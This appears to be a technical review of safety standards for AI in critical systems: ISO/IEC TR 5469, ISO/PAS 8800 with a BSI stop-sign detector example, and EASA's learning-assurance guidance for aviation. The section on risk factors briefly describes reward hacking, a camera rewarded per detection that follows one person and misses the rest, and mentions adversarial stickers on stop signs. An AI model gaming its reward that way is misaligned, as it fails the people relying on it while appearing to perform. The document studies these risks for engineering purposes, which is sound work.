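*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, a 2022 paper on critical infrastructure, cites IEC 61508 as advising against AI at Safety Integrity Level 2 or above, on a scale where 4 is the strictest. One reason is that it is hard to show that AI software is correct, simple, predictable and testable. The cited row of the standard, however, covers only AI for fault correction, and the subcommittee notes that this row is under review. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. In June 2024 India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*.

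### Usage levels and technology classes

The report classifies AI by how close it is to the safety function and by how well existing safety standards can deal with it. Usage levels from A1 to D describe how close the AI is to the safety function.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a perception network that monitors part of a factory hall. When the network detects a worker near a robot arm, the arm stops. When it detects an automated transport vehicle, the arm keeps working. The paper doesn't assign a usage level, but the system fits the definition of A1. The other rows of the table show hypothetical uses of AI in the same hall.

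| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the factory hall |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, can make automated decisions | Stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, makes no automated decisions | Reports that dirt is blocking the safety camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | Generates detection rules that later run in the safety system |
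| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | Sorts test images for the engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Slows the arm when people approach, so that a light barrier has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Counts people to help plan shifts |

The answer to the second question is a technology class. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. In Class III, engineers can't identify methods for the part the standards don't cover.

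Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The C++ libraries that execute a neural network are ordinary code and belong to Class I because, like a compiler, they contain almost no knowledge about the application. That knowledge is in the weights, which are usually too complex for people to check, so the subcommittee expects the deep-learning model itself to be in Class II or III.

Existing standards are enough for Class I at every level, and for every class at level D. For Class II at levels A1 to C, engineers must assemble "an appropriate set of requirements" from existing standards and the report's review of methods. For Class III at those levels, the subcommittee knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough. At levels A1 to C the system may learn only during development, so ISO/IEC agrees with Willers and colleagues in the dispute about learning on the road.

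This scheme, which ISO/IEC calls an example, gives engineers limited guidance. The table has the same entry for Class II at all five levels from A1 to C, so engineers can't use it to decide how much stricter to be with a detector that stops the arm than with one that only slows it. They also have to look for adequate methods before they can assign a deep network to Class II or III, so the class can't serve as a starting point for the safety work.

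The usage level can also be disputed. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns level D to an AI system that helps operators understand a hydrogen leak, because a conventional shutdown system works independently of it. But ISO/IEC's example for level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If a wrong prediction reassured operators into doing nothing, the shutdown system would have to act more often. Level C therefore seems at least as plausible, and it brings additional requirements.

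### The risk factors

The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted introduces the risk factors as a review of the literature on properties of AI systems.

The **automation and control** risk factor is the extent to which a system works without human supervision. In ISO/IEC's terms, a fully automated system carries out its whole mission without intervention, and an autonomous one can also change its own operating domain or goals. By this definition, a driverless car that must stay within its ODD is fully automated but not autonomous. Highly automated systems can behave in unexpected ways that people struggle to notice and correct. A human supervisor doesn't always help. For example, if a car drives slowly because of black ice, a driver who hasn't noticed the ice may take over because the caution seems pointless.

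**Transparency** means that the people concerned can get appropriate information about a system's internal processes. **Explainability** means that the system can express the main factors behind a result in a way people understand, which often doesn't require much transparency. Too much information can confuse people, and a clear explanation can still be wrong. The subcommittee warns that understanding the middle layers of a deep network is not enough to justify its behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers may invalidate the explanation.

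**Complex environments and vague specifications.** Engineers can't precisely define a tolerable level of safety from only a vague description of what the system should do. The subcommittee's example, like Salay and Czarnecki's, is detecting every pedestrian. Existing industrial standards define person detection more concretely, for instance as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a set tolerance. Such a definition is easier to apply in a factory hall, where trained staff move around a known area, than on a public road.

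**Data drift and concept drift.** These are easiest to distinguish by splitting the joint distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x)

Data drift is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs to the system. It can result from the seasons or from a replacement sensor with slightly different electronics. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also counts training data that never matched the application as data drift, whereas the Bosch lists treat that separately from change over time. Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), the correct answer for a given input. The report's example is a system that measures distance to judge whether a worker is far enough from a machine. If the machine starts running faster, the same distance may no longer be safe. The report's definition of concept drift is muddled because it says that the inputs change too, but in this example they stay the same.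 For a car's perception network, a new type of scooter would cause data drift, and a law that gave an existing road sign a new meaning would cause concept drift.

**Learning from the environment.** A system that learns from rewards may collect them without doing its job. Salay and colleagues described this kind of reward hazard, which doesn't arise in a perception network. For example, a moving camera rewarded for each person it detects may follow one person around and miss what happens elsewhere. A system that learns this way may also try dangerous actions while it explores.

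**Adversarial inputs.** Some malicious inputs break the software, for example by overflowing its memory, and ordinary security standards cover these. Others leave the software running correctly but make the model compute a wrong answer. Adversarial examples often work on several network architectures, and many pre-trained models are public, so the subcommittee considers practical attacks very likely. It accepts that developers may sometimes omit protection if only the potential attackers could be harmed. This exception doesn't apply to cars, because a sticker on a stop sign endangers people other than the attacker.

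**Hardware.** Processors that run AI fail at random, like other processors, and the report refers to existing standards for the relevant faults. It also cites research that found deep networks were not very vulnerable to soft errors, such as a flipped bit in memory.

**Maturity of the technology.** New technology carries risks that nobody knows about yet, while people may become careless about technology they know well.

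The level of automation is the clearest example of how these factors differ from the concerns on a perception list. If an operator confirms every decision of a person detector and the company later removes the operator, the risk grows even though the network's weights and errors stay the same. Conversely, Willers and colleagues list bad labels as a separate concern, but ISO/IEC does not include them among its risk factors. It covers them in the later clause on verification, as one of the main causes of errors in learning. An engineer who used only the risk factors as a checklist for a detector would therefore miss them.

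### How the measures relate to the risk factors

The report mentions some measures directly alongside the risk factors.

| Risk factor | Measures named with it |
|---|---|
| Automation and control | A technical or human supervisor, simulations of what a decision would lead to |
| Transparency and explainability | Visualising internal layers, simpler models, documented evaluation of how interpretable a model is |
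| Complex environment, vague specification | A very detailed specification, training data that cover the environment |
| Data drift | Better input data, retraining, correction factors |
| Concept drift | Drift detection, selecting or reweighting training examples, retraining |
| Learning from the environment | An independent check on rewards, a reward function trained in advance |
| Adversarial inputs | Adversarial training, removing or randomising disturbances, combining several models |
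| Hardware | Fault models from existing standards |
| Maturity | Monitoring in use, awareness training |

These suggestions come from the literature, and the subcommittee reports that some have failed. For example, researchers have found attacks that defeat MagNet and Defense-GAN, two methods meant to turn an adversarial image back into a harmless one. Most of the advice is in later clauses, which are organized by engineering task (testing, architecture and process) rather than by risk factor.

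The clause on testing ties measures to the hazards of a particular machine. If the hazard analysis for the robot arm identifies a worker kneeling behind a pallet, the engineers check that the data include such scenes and that the test images cover all reasonable variations, such as different clothing and light. They also need enough images, with enough diversity, and the detector's answers must remain stable across images that a person would consider equivalent. For the size of the test set, the report refers to target failure rates and confidence intervals without giving a formula. The usual calculation assumes n independent, representative test images and no misses. Engineers can then be 95% confident that the miss rate is below p if

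(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or approximately n ≥ 3/p

Showing that a miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 images with no misses, and the result would hold only for scenes like those in the test.

The same clause describes a problem for any table that pairs concerns with mitigations. In conventional software, engineers try to design mitigations that don't interfere with each other, so that they can test each one separately. In a network, images added to reduce one risk can change how it handles another, as Abrecht and colleagues noted for rare classes. Engineers therefore have to repeat the earlier tests after each addition.

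The subcommittee prefers an architecture that tolerates failures to one that relies only on improving the AI. It describes three patterns, which engineers can combine:

- **Back-up.** As in the safety cage that Borg and colleagues favoured, a monitor switches to a function without AI. It may also react to suspicious outputs, or turn the machine off.
- **Supervision.** A conventional function keeps the AI's output within safe limits. Limits that are too tight remove the benefit of using AI.
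- **Redundancy.** Several models produce an answer, and a voter combines them. Egawa and Mariani's slides call for this pattern where neither of the others is possible.

Turning off the power is a reasonable back-up for a robot arm but not for a car in fast traffic. Supervision suits control better than perception, because a supervisor can cap the arm's speed, but limiting a detector's output can't reveal that it has missed a person. Perception therefore depends more on redundancy, which is weak if the models miss the same things. To make this less likely, ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware.

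### From report to specification

A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification intended to succeed TR 5469. ISO/IEC first planned a single document with both requirements and guidance, but in May 2024 it registered the requirements as a separate first part. *Artificial intelligence*, the project notice from the German standards institute DIN, describes requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. The British standards body BSI describes the second part as guidance in its *New Work Item Proposal*, and also lists a document of worked examples.

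All these documents still cover properties and risk factors, but the requirements would give assessors something to check a product against, which the 2024 report does not. In April 2026, Kurzidem and colleagues called TS 22440 the most promising upcoming standard for their detector but said that engineers could not use it yet. They used the life cycle from ISO/PAS 8800 instead, although that document is for road vehicles and they were working on a factory robot.

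## ISO/PAS 8800: causes of AI errors in road vehicles

Kurzidem and colleagues took the life cycle for their factory robot from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which engineers usually call ISO/PAS 8800. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard. ISO put the final draft to a vote from August to October 2024 and published the 172-page specification in December.

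Unlike ISO/IEC TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800 contains requirements that a project must meet. ISO sells the full text for 227 Swiss francs, and the free preview ends with the introduction, so only buyers can see ISO's classes of root causes and its detailed discussion of safety-related properties. However, a public report, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), restates many of the requirements and then applies them to a stop-sign detector. Hawkins, of the University of York, wrote the report for the British standards body BSI and sits on the BSI committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee responsible for ISO/PAS 8800.

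### Scope and division of work

The specification applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle, such as roadside equipment that detects objects, but not the development of that AI. It focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

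Perception is therefore only one application of ISO/PAS 8800. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to this unit, but ISO 21448 doesn't, because the unit needs no awareness of the traffic situation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's remaining charge, and combines it only with ISO 26262 because the system has no complex sensors.

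For malfunctions, ISO adapts the relevant clauses of ISO 26262. The ISO draft of August 2024 named parts 4 (system development), 6 (software development) and 8 (supporting processes) of that standard. One annex is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, like the one Salay and Czarnecki carried out on the software part in 2018. Another annex covers how to identify software units inside a neural network, which is a difficulty because many ISO 26262 methods apply to single units and a trained network has no obvious ones.

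For functional insufficiencies, ISO/PAS 8800 extends the concepts of ISO 21448. Engineers apply these extended concepts to what a neural network has learned, but they still have to show under ISO 26262 that the code and processor running the network are sound.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover hazard analysis, which engineers do for the whole vehicle under the two older standards or under documents such as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this division. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates or similar targets for the AI component, and the paper argues that the older standards don't provide such targets for SAE Level 3 cars. If the criticism is right, a team could satisfy every clause of ISO/PAS 8800 while working towards an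 arbitrary target.

### From root cause to vehicle behaviour

ISO proposes a causal model of functional insufficiencies and uses it to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk. The clause on this model describes a cause-and-effect chain, sorts root causes into classes and classifies errors by their impact on safety.

According to the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in an AI element can lead to dangerous vehicle behaviour. Hawkins uses "AI error" as the general term and traces such errors to functional insufficiencies, systematic faults or random hardware failures. The table matches the two sets of terms and adds hypothetical examples for a stop-sign detector.

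| Cause | Resulting AI error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency, activated by a triggering condition | Output insufficiency | In heavy rain the detector misses a sign, because it learned from few rainy images |
| Systematic fault | Systematic error | A programming mistake shifts every detected box to the left |
| Random hardware fault | Random hardware error | A flipped bit in memory deletes a detection |

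The root cause comes one step before the first column. In the first row, it might be a data collection plan that included too few rainy days. At the other end, whether the car drives through the junction depends on its other components, as in the ISO 21448 model.

This chain resembles the one in the Bosch papers, but ISO gives the causes much less space. According to the table of contents, the root cause classes take up about one page, compared with about six for the analysis of data sets and about fifteen for the annex on measures. One page is too short for a list like Abrecht and colleagues' fourteen concerns with explanations. ISO instead requires each project to analyse its own system and data, so engineers write the detailed list of causes themselves.

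Abrecht and colleagues state that the concept of safety concerns has inspired upcoming standards, including ISO/PAS 8800. Their claim is plausible but hard to check. ISO traces the specification's concepts to annexes of ISO 21448 and of its 2025 document on automated driving systems. The introduction doesn't mention the Bosch papers, but this proves little because it discusses only other standards documents. In one striking overlap, the Bosch list of 2023 and 2024 includes the gap between intention, specification and implementation, and the specification's August 2024 draft has a heading called "Alignment of intention". Either group could have taken the idea from the other, or both could have taken it from the same discussions.

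ISO also describes safety-related properties, which developers can use to build the claim that a system is free of unreasonable risk. They are a subset of the general properties in ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard for AI that covers qualities such as robustness and explainability. Pavlitska and colleagues rejected them as too broad, but they are not meant to work alone. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO recommends deriving the requirements for an AI system from six inputs, and the properties are only one of them. The others are:

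- what the system is supposed to do;
- the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers have assigned to it;
- the definition of its input space;
- safety analyses of the AI system;
- functional insufficiencies that come to light in operation.

These inputs make a property testable, much as Schnitzer and colleagues narrowed robustness to robustness in fog.

### How measures attach to causes

ISO/PAS 8800 links causes to measures through requirements, not through a table like the one Willers and colleagues published in 2020. As Hawkins restates the rule, every refined AI safety requirement must either come from a safety requirement on the AI system, an assumption or a critical scenario, or address a possible influencing factor or root cause of a functional insufficiency or triggering condition. Developers must also justify why the refined requirements are enough to meet the original safety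 requirements, or to prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies.

A reviewer can follow the trace from any measure to the requirement it serves, and from that requirement to the cause or hazard it addresses. Like a safety case built on a list, the trace covers only causes that someone has already thought of.

Developers then choose architectural measures, which concern how components are combined, and development measures, which concern how a component is made. ISO/PAS 8800 requires measures both to make the components meet their requirements and to reduce the risk from the errors that remain. Developers must argue that the whole combination is effective. An annex to the August 2024 draft gives examples under the headings in the first column. The last column names the most similar Bosch concerns of 2024.

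| Group of measures | Examples | Similar Bosch concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural redundancy | Components that back each other up | None in particular, since it limits the effect of any wrong output |
| Data distributions | Handling unfamiliar inputs and distribution shift | Coverage, shift over time, domain mismatch |
| Training | Robust learning, data augmentation, calibrated confidence, maps of influential pixels | Idiosyncrasies of training, brittleness, uncertainty, incomprehensibility |
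| Monitoring and modification | Watching the environment in use, changing the model | Shift over time |
| Alignment of intention | Bringing behaviour into line with what people want | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation |
| Target execution environment | Shrinking the network, analysing differences | Partly safety-agnostic evaluation, which includes slow inference |

The last group has the weakest counterpart in the Bosch papers. Developers usually train a network on powerful machines and then fit it onto the car's computer. In knowledge distillation, for example, they train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The small network may make mistakes that the large one doesn't, so test results for the large network may not apply to the small one. Hawkins lists a requirement to identify such differences between the development and target environments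 and evaluate their effect on safety.

Some of the training measures, such as the maps of influential pixels, only help people analyse a network, as do some of KI Absicherung's mechanisms. The annex has no separate headings for labelling errors or leakage between data sets. These fall under the data clause, which sets out a life cycle for every data set, from requirements and design through verification and validation to maintenance.

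That clause centres on "dataset insufficiencies", weaknesses in the data that could affect safety. Developers must look for these insufficiencies and their root causes, determine whether they could violate an AI safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, describes how to do this for camera and other perception data, with separate steps for collecting, annotating, curating and maintaining the data.

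The specification calls for collecting field data after release, evaluating the risk found in the field and, where necessary, retraining. The heading on retraining is "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", a sequence that agrees with the advice of Willers and colleagues on updates.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not settle how much mitigation is enough, which Willers and colleagues had also hoped standardisation would do. ISO states that the range of applications is too wide, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to achieve an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to justify its own thresholds.

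### The BSI stop-sign detector

In Hawkins's example, a camera-based network finds traffic signs for an automated car. It draws a box around each sign in each frame and classifies the sign. Other software combines these detections with other information over time and determines what the car does. The report covers only functional insufficiencies, on the assumption that engineers deal with hardware and programming faults elsewhere.

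The vehicle-level analysis starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers derive requirements for the network from that number, the frame rate, the braking distance and other assumptions. They then refine the network requirements into requirements for training and data.

| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements from the vehicle analysis | Detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames when one is within 80 metres; do not report absent signs, to a level of 99% per frame; locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
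| Machine-learning requirements | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs; the same score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage |
| Data requirements | Images representative of the car's camera; only signs found on UK roads; boxes that include the hidden part of a sign; equal numbers of each sign; every viable combination of the listed conditions |

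Hawkins doesn't show how the 95% requirement follows from the acceptable number of misses. Fog that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next, so misses in successive frames aren't independent. If they were, the chance of missing a sign in ten successive frames would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. A detector that detected 19 signs in every frame and never detected a twentieth could satisfy the requirement. Setting the requirement per sign rather than per frame would bring it closer to the hazard.

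Mean average precision creates a similar problem. Precision is the share of the network's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

The mean is then usually taken over classes or over several levels of overlap between the detected and the true box. Suppose a detector makes no false detections but never finds 10% of the signs, however low its confidence threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it meets the machine-learning requirement, but it detects signs in only 90% of frames and the safety requirement is 95%. Hawkins says that developers have to justify the 0.90 threshold against the safety requirements, but doesn't do so.

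The suspected cause of error in the example is a gap in the data. Hawkins describes about 52,000 images from German roads with 43 classes of sign. The developers reserve 20% of each class for internal testing. When they check the images against the listed conditions, they find too few with heavy rain. They fill the gap with synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog, and inspect random samples of the AI-generated images.

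A shortage of this kind is almost inevitable. The list has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Across 43 classes, that is more than 74,000 combinations of class and conditions, and the set has about 52,000 images. Some combinations are not viable, and the developers merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class, but developers who took the requirement literally would still need synthetic images for much of the set. The network could then learn from artefacts of the generator, and the check on random samples might not reveal this.

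The developers also remove signs that don't occur in the UK and accept images from a different camera, because it performs comparably and has the same resolution. Abrecht and colleagues would call the different camera a potential domain mismatch. Hawkins adds in a footnote that the images should reflect where the camera sits on the car, but he doesn't mention the camera's position when he describes the check.

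The developers retrain a network that had served in an automated truck. They train many candidates, keep those that meet both machine-learning requirements on the internal test data, and choose one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People who took no part in development assemble a separate verification set, with extra images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. This separation addresses the leakage concern in the Bosch lists.

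The developers expect fog to be especially hard for the car's sensors. They add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images and measure when the score falls below 0.90. The main reported result is that the selected model meets the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5.

Hawkins doesn't convert the 0.5 figure into metres of visibility or match it to the low, medium and high fog in the requirement. His goal is for the detector to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but he gives no score for human drivers. He also reports no corresponding result for rain, the condition for which the developers had found the data gap and added synthetic images. The example shows how to trace a cause to a requirement and a measure, but it provides no evidence that this measure worked.

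ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the team responsible for the larger system about conditions in which the AI system doesn't meet its requirements. Hawkins suggests that this team might respond by allowing operation only up to a certain level of fog. A weakness that the network's developers can't remove then becomes a limit on the ODD, provided the car can measure fog reliably enough to stay within the limit.

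### Revision since 2024

ISO is already replacing the specification. According to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO abandoned two projects for a revised PAS in two parts, the second, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, in March. By then it had listed the first part of a new series as a preliminary item, to be a full International Standard instead of a PAS.

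The same catalogue lists 7 October 2026 as the formal registration date for two parts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the vocabulary and concepts for the whole series, so a revised causal model would probably appear there. Its scope already replaces the three kinds of error in the 2024 text with the single term "AI errors". ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to contain general requirements that don't depend on the AI method. Later parts are to cover specific methods such as machine learning.

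Language models are one area where ISO/PAS 8800 may need more detail. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines their use in vehicles and finds that the standard has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people want. It describes existing solutions as incomplete for these models.

The ISO working group on safety and AI began work on two companion reports on 2 June 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could help with choosing measures such as mean average precision. The 2024 edition remains the published text until the new series appears.

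## Aviation: learning-assurance objectives in place of a list of concerns

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each car project to work out its own causes of error. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead concentrates on the development work, setting objectives for what the company seeking approval should do, document or verify. For most objectives, it also gives examples of acceptable evidence.

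The approach comes from development assurance for conventional aircraft software. Nobody can test such software on every possible input, so authorities also check how developers produced it, for example whether every piece of code traces back to a requirement. Thomas and Conrad point out in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (2025) that development assurance doesn't fit trained networks, because nobody can match individual weights to requirements.

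EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* therefore adds learning assurance, which covers all planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and generalise and withstand disturbances well enough.

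### From a research project to draft rules

EASA explored the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company, in 2020 and 2021 reports on design assurance for neural networks. Their work included a system that guides landings from camera images. EASA's later guidance cites the 2020 report on several technical points, including its finding that theoretical guarantees for large networks were usually too weak to be useful.

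EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, published in December 2021, covers systems that assist a person. The March 2024 edition added Level 2 systems, which can act automatically while a person oversees them. Neither edition is binding. In June 2026 EASA proposed a third edition that also covers Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. A driverless car would be closest to Level 3, which the 2024 objectives were not written for.

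EASA is still preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA also planned to issue a proposal in 2026 that would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

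Industry is writing its own standard in parallel. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that set technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019. Its first publication, in April 2021, was a "statement of concerns", so aviation engineers also began by describing problems. The planned standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is meant to define a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning.

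The committee has missed its target dates for publishing ED-324. Thomas and Conrad report that publication was planned for the end of 2024. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and slides from August 2025 by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 among the standards under development.

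### The W-shaped process

The V model, which ISO 26262 also follows, assumes that engineers build software once. Developers build a neural network twice, first by training it and then by converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. EASA therefore joins two Vs into a W, with a round of verification after each build. Existing practice covers the top of the W, where engineers pass requirements down from the aircraft and check the finished component against them. The steps in between are specific to learning.

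The team starts with a plan and a set of requirements. Aircraft engineers have already described the conditions in which the whole system will operate, and the team refines these into an ODD for the learned component, adding parameters that matter only to the network, such as camera contrast or blur caused by vibration. The ODD may be narrower than the system's operating conditions if the network performs badly in some of them. Occasionally it is wider, because data from outside the operating range can improve performance within it. Experts review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. The team also writes data quality requirements covering origin, accuracy, labelling and representativeness.

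Next, developers collect, label and clean the data and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions of the network, and the test set only for verification. They must be able to trace every data point to its source and reproduce every operation on it.

Before training, developers choose the architecture and the loss function and set acceptable levels for each metric. EASA does not currently accept networks that keep learning in service, so developers also confirm that theirs will not. They then train the network, record the learning curves and repeat the process until the results on the validation set are good enough. They also need evidence that the training is reproducible.

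The first V ends with verification on the test set. The team measures performance, checks the requirements and examines how the network reacts to disturbed inputs. If the results are poor, the team may change the data or the training settings, but it may then need a new, independent test set. Once the network passes, the team records a final description of the model.

In the second V, engineers turn this model into software or hardware for the aircraft. They remove the parts needed only for training and may change the number format to speed up the calculations. Any change that alters the network's behaviour, such as removing some of its weights, has to go back through the learning steps. Engineers then run the same test set on the deployed model, look for effects of the different hardware, and test the component with its real sensors. EASA says that graphics processors, which developers commonly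 use for neural networks, will need separate guidance, partly because their timing can be unpredictable.

Finally, the team carries out what EASA calls "verification of verification", checking that the ODD was correct, that the test set covered all of it, and that nobody skipped a test or left a discrepancy unexplained.

### Three car concerns and the objectives that answer them

The table takes three concerns from the 2024 Bosch list. The letters in EASA's codes show the part of the process: DA for planning and requirements, DM for data, LM for learning and IMP for implementation.

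| Concern | EASA objectives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | DA-03, DM-07, DM-08, LM-16 | Reviewed list of ODD parameters and ranges; analysis of gaps in the data; statistical comparison with the expected distribution; performance for all pairs of parameters |
| Leakage between training and test data | DA-04, DM-06, DM-07 | Written requirement for independence; three separate data sets; a check against that requirement |
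| Brittleness | LM-11 to LM-13, IMP-09, IMP-10 | Effect of changes in the training data; tests with sensor noise across the ODD; tests with bad weather, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs |

Engineers can look for gaps in coverage by dividing the space of ODD parameters into cells and counting the data points in each, but the number of cells soon makes this impractical. The conditions for Hawkins's stop-sign detector made 1,728 combinations. If EASA's "all pairs" means every pair of levels from two different conditions, there are only 183 pairs to cover, and 25 well-chosen images could contain them all. The team would need many more images to meet the other data requirements, but the pairwise check could still miss a weakness that appears only when fog, low light and a half-hidden sign coincide.

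EASA also accepts that nobody can list all the possible backgrounds in an image. For such data it suggests a method from the 2020 Daedalean report, which uses a function to estimate the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution. Engineers can check that the function gives high values to suitable data sets and low values to unsuitable ones without labelled images, but they need examples of unsuitable data, and these may not resemble the gaps in their own data set.

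EASA is less strict about data leakage for less critical systems, where it may accept some overlap between the test set and the other sets.

EASA divides brittleness into several questions, including whether small changes in the training data or a different random initialisation produce a noticeably different network, and whether ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, change the trained network's output. Robustness tests cover adverse conditions. EASA expects formal methods to help, since an optimisation algorithm can search for an input that makes the network fail, but so far these methods give results only for the region around individual inputs.

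### What each approach demands that the other lacks

EASA expects developers to give a numerical generalisation bound, which neither Bosch list requires. The generalisation gap G is the difference between the network's error on the training data and its expected error in operation. A bound is a statement that G stays below a tolerance ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A classical bound for N training examples is

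G < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where d, the VC dimension, measures how complex the functions are that a type of model can represent. If d were one million and δ were 0.05, developers would need about 730 million training examples to guarantee a gap below 0.1. The formula is therefore of little use for large networks.

EASA lets developers derive a bound from the test set instead, which avoids the dependence on complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate in operation exceeds the error rate on n test images by less than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), again with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.1, 150 images are enough, and for a margin of 0.001, about 1.5 million. The bound holds only if the images are independent samples of the operating conditions, so leakage or poor coverage would invalidate it.

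The 2024 Bosch list covers the side effects of imbalances that developers introduce on purpose, for example by adding images of a rare class. EASA includes sampling errors among the biases to look for, but none of its learning-assurance objectives deals with these side effects. One of its suggested checks could encourage such imbalances. Engineers compress the data to two or three dimensions, plot them, and expect the points to fill the plot evenly. If they don't, the engineers thin out the clusters or add examples in the gaps. The data may then no longer follow the natural distribution, although EASA separately requires them to do so under representativeness.

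### Whether objectives are easier to audit

An auditor can usually see what to check for an objective. If a company has to keep three separate data sets, the auditor can ask for the files and compare them. A concern such as leakage describes a danger but includes no criterion for when a team has dealt with it. Schnitzer and colleagues responded to this problem by turning concerns into requirements that the evidence can fail to meet.

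The advantage is smaller for objectives that require more judgement. EASA wants complete data sets, but says that assessing completeness takes several methods, extensive expert work and a case-by-case decision. Companies also set their own acceptable levels of robustness and stability. An auditor can easily confirm that a company has set a threshold, but must still judge whether it is strict enough, a question that Willers and colleagues left open for every concern. EASA (2026) told aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific to consider the themes of its framework together, "rather than as separate checklists".

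A company can also meet an easily audited objective without solving the problem behind it. For safety-related systems, EASA takes independence of the test set to mean that it shares no data point with the other sets. But successive video frames of the same runway approach count as different data points, so a developer could put every other frame in the test set and still pass a comparison of the files. EASA expects a strict application of its definition for more critical systems, so a careful authority would probably object, but it would need to know about the danger of near-identical frames, which Willers and colleagues describe in their concern about data separation.

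Even a company that took every objective seriously could deploy a network with an unlisted weakness. For example, a runway detector might rely on the contrast between the runway and green grass. If the colour of the surroundings was not an ODD parameter, the team could fill every cell and test every pair, and the detector might still miss a runway surrounded by dry, brown land.

In conventional software, engineers can find unintended functions by measuring which parts of the code their tests have executed and investigating the rest. Thomas and Conrad, drawing on work by Dmitriev and colleagues, explain that this fails for neural networks because a single random input can execute most of the code. EASA relies on its verification of verification and on explanation methods to give some confidence that a network has no unintended behaviour.

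Thomas and Conrad also describe an alternative to detailed objectives, in which developers argue that a system has the three "overarching properties" of intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means roughly that anything the system does beyond its intended function is harmless. This property would cover the runway detector's unlisted weakness, but the developers would need evidence about behaviour they hadn't discovered.

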